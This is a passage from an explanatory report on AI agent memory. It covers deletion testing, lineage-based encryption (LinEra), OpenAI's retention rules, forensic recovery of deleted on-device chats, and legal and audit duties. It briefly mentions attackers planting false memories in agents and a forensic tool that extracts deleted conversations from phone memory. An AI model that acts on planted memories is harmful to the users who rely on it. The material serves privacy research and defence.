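The experiments also showed that a deletion test can miss information that appears in a model's replies. The scoring program looked for the code in one field of the reply, but the instructions asked the models to put it in another. Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, although the code appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104. A tester should therefore search the full text of every reply.

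Testing can also undo part of a deletion, because an agent that answers with the code and saves its answer has stored a new copy. In 76 cases where Qwen had revealed the code, it revealed it again in a new session 64 times when it couldn't save its earlier answer and all 76 times when it could. Testers should run each probe on a copy of the memory store and then discard that copy.

Saleh and colleagues did not include agents that kept the original message, so their results can't show how much the deletion reduced recovery. The check before deletion, in the first step above, provides the missing baseline.

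### When other records give the secret away

Unlike a random door code, many secrets can be inferred from Alice's other messages. Suppose she asks her agent to forget that Ben is moving out. The store may still contain a van booking in his name, a draft advertisement for a lodger and a reminder to take him off the electricity bill.

*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion with 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations. Each secret had about eight supporting messages. None of these revealed the secret alone, but an average of 16 different combinations of them did. To forget the secret, a system had to delete every message that stated it and at least one message from each combination. Deleting three well-chosen supporting messages was enough on average to break up all the combinations, and no secret required deleting more than five.

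The researchers measured recovery in two ways. In one, the agent answered a multiple-choice question using its own memory search. In the other, the same model received all surviving records derived from the secret's statement or its supporting messages. It could decline to answer, and it had to choose correctly with the options in two orders. The ranges cover five memory designs, each tested with four models.

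| What the system deleted | Recovered through the agent's own search | Recovered from surviving records |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The messages stating the secret | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Also the ten messages a search ranked highest | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Also ten messages chosen by a language model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

An operator who only questioned the agent would greatly overestimate how much it had forgotten. In one setup that stored every message unchanged, the agent could answer only 7.5% of the questions after the model-guided cleanup, but the surviving records still revealed 41.4% of the secrets.

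The clean-up failed mainly because the search missed much of the evidence. The system searched for messages related to the deletion request and let the model choose which of the top 20 to delete, but those 20 contained only about half of the supporting messages. On a subset of 144 secrets, deleting all 20 messages still left 43% to 72% of the secrets recoverable. When the model chose from 60 messages but still deleted only ten, recovery fell by 12 to 24 percentage points.

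Some supporting messages share few words with the request. One user wanted the agent to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. The evidence included a hiring record, an ownership filing and messages about the couple, and the search ranked them anywhere from 3rd to 141st. Zhang and colleagues suggest following the people and firms named in the request, since every piece of evidence in this case mentioned one of them or something directly linked to them. Alice could do the same by searching her export for "Ben" as well as "moving".

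These percentages don't predict how often real secrets survive, because the researchers built each trail of evidence deliberately. In the direct test, they also gave the model the relevant records, which a thief would have to find. Deleting more also removes unrelated messages. In the three designs that write their own summaries, about six of the ten extra messages the model chose had nothing to do with the secret.

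### Encryption that follows the lineage graph

For a secret like the door code, the main task is to erase everything derived from the original message. Doing this record by record requires finding each copy, including those in backups that the operator can't easily change. LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, avoids this search by making each memory's encryption key depend on the keys of the memories it was derived from.

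The key for a source, such as Alice's message, comes from a master secret. The key for a derived memory is

key = HKDF(keys of all parents ‖ the memory's own value from the master secret)

where HKDF is a standard function for producing keys. To read Alice's profile entry, the software needs the key to the daily summary, and for that it needs the key to her message. If it can no longer produce the message's key, it can't read the fact, the summary or the profile entry either. Copies in last night's backup become unreadable at the same moment. Each memory also has its own value, so Alice can delete one wrong fact without losing the message behind it.

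The software must be able to give up one key without losing the rest. It does this by arranging the values in a tree, in which it computes each lower value by hashing the one above:

```
          master
         /      \
        A        B
       / \      / \
      1   2    3   4
```

Suppose value 1 belongs to Alice's message. To delete value 1, the software destroys it along with the master and A. It keeps value 2 and also B, from which it can compute values 3 and 4. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so value 1 can't be recovered from value 2 or B. In the real system the tree has 32 levels, and each deletion adds at most about 1.3 kilobytes to the data the software must keep.

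LinEra encrypts embeddings in groups, using a key that depends on every embedding in the group. When a user deletes a message, the software rebuilds each affected group without the embeddings of anything derived from that message, and old copies of the group become unreadable.

In the largest test, the researchers planted 71 secrets, had the system forget them, and then gave an attacker every file and all the current keys.

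| Method | Secrets the attacker recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory | 67 |
| LinEra, recording everything the writer saw as a parent | 0 |

Separate keys protected the deleted messages but not the summaries and facts the model had written from them, because the keys to those still worked. Ameur and colleagues also offer a proof, which is stronger evidence than 71 trials. It shows that, if the standard cryptography is sound, an attacker with the files and current keys learns essentially nothing about the text of deleted messages or of anything recorded as derived from them.

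The proof assumes that the attacker has no copy of the master secret from before the deletion, which would decrypt any backup of the encrypted memories. Without that secret, those backups are harmless. The operator should therefore leave the master secret out of ordinary backups, for example by keeping it in a hardware module. Nobody can prove that an employee didn't copy the secret earlier, though a module that never releases its keys would make copying much harder. Ameur and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an operator can show that no key exists anywhere for the deleted data.

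LinEra also wouldn't solve the problem that MemCut measures. The van booking doesn't descend from Alice's message about Ben, so it would remain readable.

### What complete deletion costs

LinEra erases every memory that the model wrote with the deleted message in view, including memories that don't mention its contents. By the survival formula given with the lineage graph, if Alice deletes a random share *p* of all turns, the share of memories based on *f* turns that she loses is about

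1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

When she deletes 1% of her turns, this comes to

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4% for memories based on 4 turns

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73% for memories based on 130 turns

Real memories vary in how many turns they are based on. In the largest test, whole-session summaries were based on an average of 181.5 turns, and the formula gives a loss of 84% for that average. Applying the formula to each memory separately gives 77%, because memories based on few turns survive more often. The measured loss was 73%.

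The agent's answers got worse as a result. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, on a scale up to 100. Ameur and colleagues scored only questions that relied on evidence Alice's counterpart in the test hadn't deleted, so a lower score reflects damage to information the agent should have kept.

| | Notes on whole sessions | Notes on four turns |
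|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| After deleting 1% of turns | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting lost notes | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| After deleting 10% of turns | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| The same, after rewriting lost notes | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Rewriting meant having the model summarise the affected passages again from the remaining messages. For whole sessions, this took 19 minutes on one powerful graphics processor after a 1% deletion. An operator that discards transcripts once the agent has made notes couldn't repair the damage this way.

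Systems that use more earlier messages to write each memory lose the most memories when something is deleted. mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory, so one deletion affects many of the memories written afterwards. In a run with 60 messages, only 3 of 130 memories survived the deletions. The encryption itself takes little time, and a typical deletion took 9 milliseconds with a million stored items.

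These tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Larger models may copy secrets more or less often, which would change how much the other methods leak. But LinEra's guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

### What OpenAI says it deletes

Most people can't inspect the files in the products they use, so they depend on the provider's stated rules. The table shows how the rules in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* apply to Alice's door code.

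| What Alice does | What happens | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the code less | The chat or file it came from |
| Deletes the chat | The chat disappears at once, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days | A separate saved memory or file |
| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
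| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and saved memories |

The first of these only hides the code. To remove it, Alice has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then check the memory summary, her other chats (including archived ones), her saved files and any connected apps. If the plumber emailed her the code and ChatGPT can read her Gmail, it could find the code there again. Disconnecting Gmail prevents that, but doesn't delete any chat that already quotes the email.

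OpenAI describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details, so Alice can't treat it as proof of deletion. After deleting everything, she should ask for the code in a new chat with memory switched on. Updates can take time to spread, so she should repeat the test a few days later and again after 30 days, when she can also check a new export.

A user can't check OpenAI's logs and backups. OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule also has exceptions for chats it has already separated from the user's identity and for data it must keep for security or legal reasons. Backups may hold a saved file for up to 30 days after someone deletes it. OpenAI applies the same 30-day limit, with exceptions, to chats with its coding agent, Codex.

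### Recovering deleted chats from a device

If Alice ran a model on her own phone, her chats would stay off a provider's servers, but deleting them might not remove them from the phone. In October 2026, Georgia Tech publicised ORISA, a forensic tool that recovers deleted chats from Android apps that run models on the phone. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues explain how it works in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*.

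While such an app runs, the phone's working memory holds the conversation as a list of numbered word fragments, along with a cache of the model's intermediate results. In one app, IRIS, pressing "new chat" removed the app's reference to the cache but left the cache in memory. The app had saved no chats to disk, so a search of its files would have suggested that the conversation was gone.

ORISA copies an AI chat app's working memory, finds the word fragments and turns them back into text. It also loads the recovered cache into a fresh copy of the same model, so that an investigator can question it about the deleted conversation. The researchers tested ten apps with three models and two context sizes, for a total of 60 combinations. They recovered everything in the active context, plus some older text that the app's model could no longer use. The reloaded model could therefore provide information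 that the original could not. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one experiment in which the reloaded model recovered 26 facts, while the original session could recall only 14.

The method requires forensic access to the phone, and the app must still be running when investigators seize the phone. Recovering chats from a phone doesn't show that anyone could recover them this way from a cloud provider. Developers could reduce the risk by overwriting the cache when a user deletes a chat. LinEra wouldn't help, because its guarantee doesn't cover working memory at the time of deletion.

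Cloud services can also leave traces on a user's device. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports that investigators could recover chat history and other traces from a computer even after deletion. Deleting a chat from her account may therefore not protect Alice if someone takes her laptop.

### Permanent logs and erasure

Several checks in earlier sections depend on text that Alice may want erased. A company needs the exact context to rerun a decision and old snapshots to undo an attack. Removing an entry from an append-only log also breaks the chain of hashes that makes tampering detectable.

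Logging only a hash of the text doesn't solve this, because anyone can find a five-digit code from its hash by trying every possibility. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random value before hashing:

logged hash = SHA-256(random value ‖ text)

As long as the operator has the text and the random value, an auditor can check them against the log. When Alice deletes the code, the operator destroys both. The hash stays in the log and the chain still verifies, but nobody can test a guess at the text without also guessing the random value.

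Alternatively, the operator can encrypt the text before logging it and destroy the key on request. The hashes cover the encrypted version, so they still match. This also works for snapshots and other copies that the operator can't edit. With either method, the company can no longer rerun a decision that depended on the deleted text. It can still prove that the agent retrieved a certain entry at a certain time, but not what the entry said.

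The rest of an entry can often stay. Lin and colleagues point out that a lineage record doesn't need the text of a deleted source, but they say any audit data an operator keeps must still follow the operator's erasure rules. Entries should have random identifiers, because a title such as "Alice's clinic appointment" would reveal the secret. Even then, LinEra leaves its lineage graph unencrypted, so a thief could learn when a deleted memory was written, how long it was and how many others came from it.

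Companies can also limit how long the conflict lasts. A company might keep full contexts for 90 days, to give people time to dispute an order, and then destroy the keys. If Alice asks for deletion while a dispute is open, the company could move only the disputed records to a separate store that few people can open.

A court can override such a schedule. In a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats that it would normally have deleted within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company stored them separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team. Its obligations under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it still held some data from April to September. A chat deleted that June would have disappeared from the user's app immediately, even if OpenAI still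 had a copy.

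## Legal duties and outside audits

Alice may be held responsible for knowing facts in her agent's memory that she has never read. Suppose her plumber emails that he charges €50 for same-day cancellations, and her agent saves the fee without mentioning it. Alice then cancels an hour before he is due. If a human assistant had read the email, US law would usually treat Alice as knowing about the fee.

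### When an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's

This rule belongs to the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is an influential but non-binding summary of that law in the US. Under section 5.03, a principal has notice of a fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact matters to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, reports that a federal appeals court cited this section in a case about roof shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms on the packaging, which the roofers handled but the homeowners never saw. The court attributed the roofers' knowledge to the homeowners and held the homeowners to the terms.

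Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* starts from the premise that people who choose to act through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences. Otherwise, a person could avoid unwelcome news by having someone else read their mail. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, explains an exception for disloyal agents. The law doesn't attribute to the principal knowledge that an agent gained while acting entirely against the principal's interests.

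In return, section 8.11 requires a human agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's work. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code similarly requires "ordinary diligence" in keeping the principal informed. Under section 8.12, agents must also keep accounts of the money and property they receive or pay out for the principal. A human assistant would therefore have had to tell Alice about the fee and show her every payment if she asked.

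### Whether agency law applies to software

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a legal agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else. Kleinberger (2011) concludes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program can't be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. A court that follows this view wouldn't apply section 5.03 to Alice's software.

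Alice might still owe the €50. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, argue that courts should treat such software as an instrument of the person using it. The plumber could then say that his notice reached Alice when it reached the system she had set up to read her mail. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would instead use agency law to attribute the software's conduct to people, without making the software a legal person. Courts can also hold a company responsible without choosing between these approaches. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare.

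The two theories differ more in what the software owes Alice. An instrument has no duties, so any duty to inform her or keep accounts would have to come from her contract with the provider or a statute.

Scholars also disagree about how useful agency law is as a model. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses it to identify problems such as divided loyalty and agents that know more than their principals. But Kolt doubts that monitoring, a usual remedy, will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl oppose applying the law directly and treat it as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. They also think software can be easier to monitor than people. Both views are partly right about memory. A provider can log every note its agent retrieves, which no employer could do with a human assistant's recollections, but the log won't show which note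 shaped a decision.

Even if courts applied section 5.03 to software, they would have to decide what an agent "knows", a question Chopra and White raised in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005). If storing a fact were enough, Alice would have notice of everything in hundreds of files, including notes that the agent's search never finds. If the fact had to reach the model's context, her legal position could depend on how the agent worded a search. Planted memories pose another problem, because a deceived agent isn't disloyal in the way the exception assumes. Until courts settle this, Alice would do well to have her agent send her any fees, deadlines or contract terms it saves.

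### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Alice's household agent and her employer's purchasing agent would not normally count as high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
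|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, or monitor how it works in use. The article doesn't mention memory. A note that changes how an agent ranks job applicants could well count as such an event, but a company might log only the rankings and argue that this is enough.

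Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an agent with a long memory. Suppose a hiring agent notes in January that graduates of one college tend to leave early, and in September it rejects an applicant from that college. By then, the company could have deleted the record of where the note came from, unless another law required it to keep January's log for longer.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, most providers in the first group will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. A regulator will be able to demand the logs if it gives reasons.

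### Access, correction and erasure under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agents. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including information that software has inferred. In Nowak (2017), the EU's highest court held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, if Alice's agent notes that she "is probably short of money", the note is her personal data even though she never said it.

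If Alice lives in the EU, she can ask the provider for a copy of her data, and for details of where it came from and who has received it. The provider normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. She should make this access request as well as using the export button, because the export may be designed only for the GDPR's separate right to move data to another service. That right covers only data she provided, so the export may leave out the agent's inferences.

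Alice can also have inaccurate data corrected. This is straightforward for a wrong door code but harder for an opinion or a record of something she did say. The court noted that Nowak couldn't use this right to change his wrong answers after the exam. Similarly, if Alice once said that her insurance covered floods, a note that she said so is accurate, but she can object if the agent recorded the cover as a fact. While the provider checks a disputed note, she can require the provider to stop using it, which matters if the agent might act on the note soon.

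The right to erasure has exceptions, for example when the provider needs the data for a legal claim or must keep it under another law. When a provider corrects or erases data, it must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This is one of the few rules that cover copies outside the memory store.

The GDPR protects only people. The note "Carrow delivers late" concerns a company, so Carrow can't use the GDPR to see or correct it. But "Ben is moving out in June" is Ben's data, so he can ask the provider about it even though it is in Alice's memory store.

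### The French regulator's note

In July 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and the CIANum, a council that advises on AI and digital policy, published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, a note that explains why people may struggle to use their data protection rights with AI agents. Each agent in a system can have its own memory, and some also share one. A person may not know which agent collected a fact, where it went, or which company to ask about it. In the note's example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent, and can't easily tell whether the contents are gone from all of the agent's memories. Separate memories can also become inconsistent, so outdated information may keep spreading from one agent to another.

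The note suggests several remedies:

- Each agent should have an isolated memory, without automatic access to the others.
- Memories could be limited in size and expire after a set time.
- Software could compare agents' memories to find contradictions.
- For each task, users should be able to see which data, agents and outside services were involved, and in what order.

These measures would help, but they can conflict. Software that compares isolated memories has to be able to read them all, which creates a new way for them to leak. An expiry date on Alice's message won't remove the code from her profile unless the system also follows the lineage graph. A history of each task may hold the same private details that the expiry date was meant to remove.

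CNIL and CIANum also discuss Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rule only if it is real and can change the outcome, so approving an agent's decision as a formality isn't enough. If a bank's agent recommends refusing a loan because of a stored note, a clerk who can't see the note is poorly placed to review the decision that way.

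The note is not binding. Dastra (2026), a privacy software company's newsletter, calls it exploratory, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes its contents as preliminary reflections. A provider can legally ignore the suggestion about expiry dates, but it must still comply with the GDPR's limits on how long it keeps data. CNIL and CIANum also point out that the AI Act applies to agents but has no rules specific to them. European regulators were preparing guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, expected by the end of 2026 according to the note.

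### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051, a bill on consumer agents, on 21 July 2026. It would require large online platforms to let people use agents of their choice. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released in June, calls such agents "custodial user agents" and defines them as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

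Under the draft, such an agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. It could use personal data only as far as reasonably necessary for the service, and couldn't keep the data for advertising or profiling. It also couldn't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. Providers couldn't use their terms of service to escape these duties.

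If this became law, Alice could demand a record of the payment to the false account. But the duty covers actions, so it wouldn't clearly entitle her to the note that led to the payment. The draft also exempts records she has told the agent to delete, so she could lose the evidence by clearing her history. If she ran an open-source agent for herself, she would count as its provider and have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the platforms' interfaces.

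The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed the introduced bill and found that it retains the duty to keep auditable records. The bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee but is not law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

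### What an auditor can conclude

Because these laws leave much of an agent's memory unchecked, a company may want an outside audit. The audit's value depends on what the provider lets the auditor examine.

| | Questions only | Exported memories and logs | Full access to systems and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent hold a certain fact? | Yes, if it reveals the fact, but silence proves little | Yes, if the fact is in the export | Yes, if it is in any file the auditor can search |
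| Are its notes accurate? | Only those it mentions | An error rate, if the original messages are included | The same, including notes missing from the export |
| Has anyone altered the log? | Can't tell | Detectable if an outsider kept earlier tree heads | Also who could have used the signing key |
| Did a note cause a decision? | Can't tell | Only whether the agent retrieved it | How much it changed the odds, from reruns |
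| Has deletion worked? | How often test questions expose the item | Whether it has gone from the export | Whether it has gone from files, indexes and backups |

An auditor who can only ask questions is in much the same position as Alice. With an export, the auditor can check much more, but the provider produces the export and could leave things out.

Even with full access, the auditor can't read what the model's weights contain or rule out that someone took a copy elsewhere. She also has to confirm that the system she examined is the one customers use, for example by comparing the two systems' software hashes. Her findings apply to the system as it was on the day of the audit, and the next consolidation or model update may make them outdated.

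Most published outside work has been testing of the first kind or testing of software that researchers installed themselves. Mila's HEAMS benchmarks, for instance, didn't examine what any provider holds about real customers. CNIL and CIANum suggest extending existing independent AI evaluations to cover agents' security and handling of personal data, and publishing the results. They add that this would need dedicated staff and money.

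### Who pays, and who chooses the sample

If the provider pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Warner's draft addresses this by barring certification bodies that get most of their revenue from any single agent provider or platform. The rule is weak because a certifier could still get all its income from companies it certifies, such as a third from each of three clients. Its certificates would also carry legal weight, because regulators would presume that a certified agent complied unless someone showed otherwise.

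The customer can pay for the audit instead. If Alice's employer decides how and why a provider handles personal data on its behalf, the GDPR requires their contract to allow audits by the employer or an auditor it appoints. That requirement only covers data protection, so the employer should also ask for the right to check factual notes and rerun decisions. As a consumer, Alice has no such contract, but she can complain to her data protection authority. It can audit the provider and demand access to the data at no cost to her, though it has to choose which complaints to pursue.

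The auditor should choose the sample, no matter who pays for the audit. If 200 of an agent's 5,000 notes are wrong, a provider could pick 300 correct ones, and an auditor who treated them as a random sample would conclude that the error rate was no more than about 1%, when it is actually 4%.

A Merkle tree can stop the provider from changing the notes once it knows which ones she will check:

1. The provider numbers every note, builds a tree from them, and gives the auditor the root and the number of notes.
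2. The auditor then draws 300 numbers at random.
3. The provider hands over those notes, each with a proof that it was in the tree.

The provider should add a random value to each note before hashing it, so that the auditor can't guess neighbouring notes from the hashes in a proof.

The provider could still leave bad notes out of the tree from the start. To test for this, the auditor can open ordinary accounts beforehand, have the agent save 30 harmless facts, and check that all 30 are in the tree. If the provider had left out a random 10% of notes, the chance of all 30 being there would be

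0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

This works only if the provider can't recognise the test accounts. If it can, it will include their notes and leave out others.

### Keeping memories private during an audit

An auditor who reads Alice's notes learns her secrets, and any copies the auditor takes also have to be deleted. Many tests can avoid this by using invented users, including tests of whether memories leak between accounts, whether deletion works and whether an attacker can plant a false memory.

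To check whether real notes are accurate, an auditor needs the notes and the messages behind them. The auditor can read them on the provider's computers and leave with only the counts. Software can also replace names with labels, so that Ben becomes "Person 4" in both the note and its source. But the remaining details may still identify him, and replacing names can remove information the auditor needs to judge the note.

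The auditor could also ask each user's permission, but refusals make the result less certain. Suppose 90 of 300 users refuse, and 8 of the remaining 210 notes are wrong. The error rate among those who agreed is 3.8%, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 2.7% (8/300), if all the missing notes are correct, to 33% (98/300), if all of them are wrong. The true rate is probably near the lower end, but people with sensitive notes may be the most likely to refuse, so the auditor should report the number of refusals.

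Having a model read the notes doesn't automatically protect privacy either. Chopra and White (2007) argue that privacy depends on what the software is able and empowered to do with someone's data, not on whether only software has seen it. A model that runs on the provider's computers, keeps no memory and can report only totals exposes much less than one that sends every note to another company.

### Official standards

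An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and official standards so far contain little about agent memory. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including assessing risks and assigning responsibility. Auditors can certify a company against it. A certificate is evidence that the company has suitable procedures, but its agent may still have the wrong account number for Alice's plumber.

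A more relevant standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logs, which ISO and its partner body, the IEC, have been developing. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU has formally adopted these, a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the legal duties they cover.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026, whose subjects include security and identity. Warner's draft would give NIST 180 days to identify or write technical standards for delegating authority to an agent, withdrawing that authority, and keeping auditable records of the agent's actions. Like the draft's duties on providers, these standards would cover what the agent does but not the notes it relies on.
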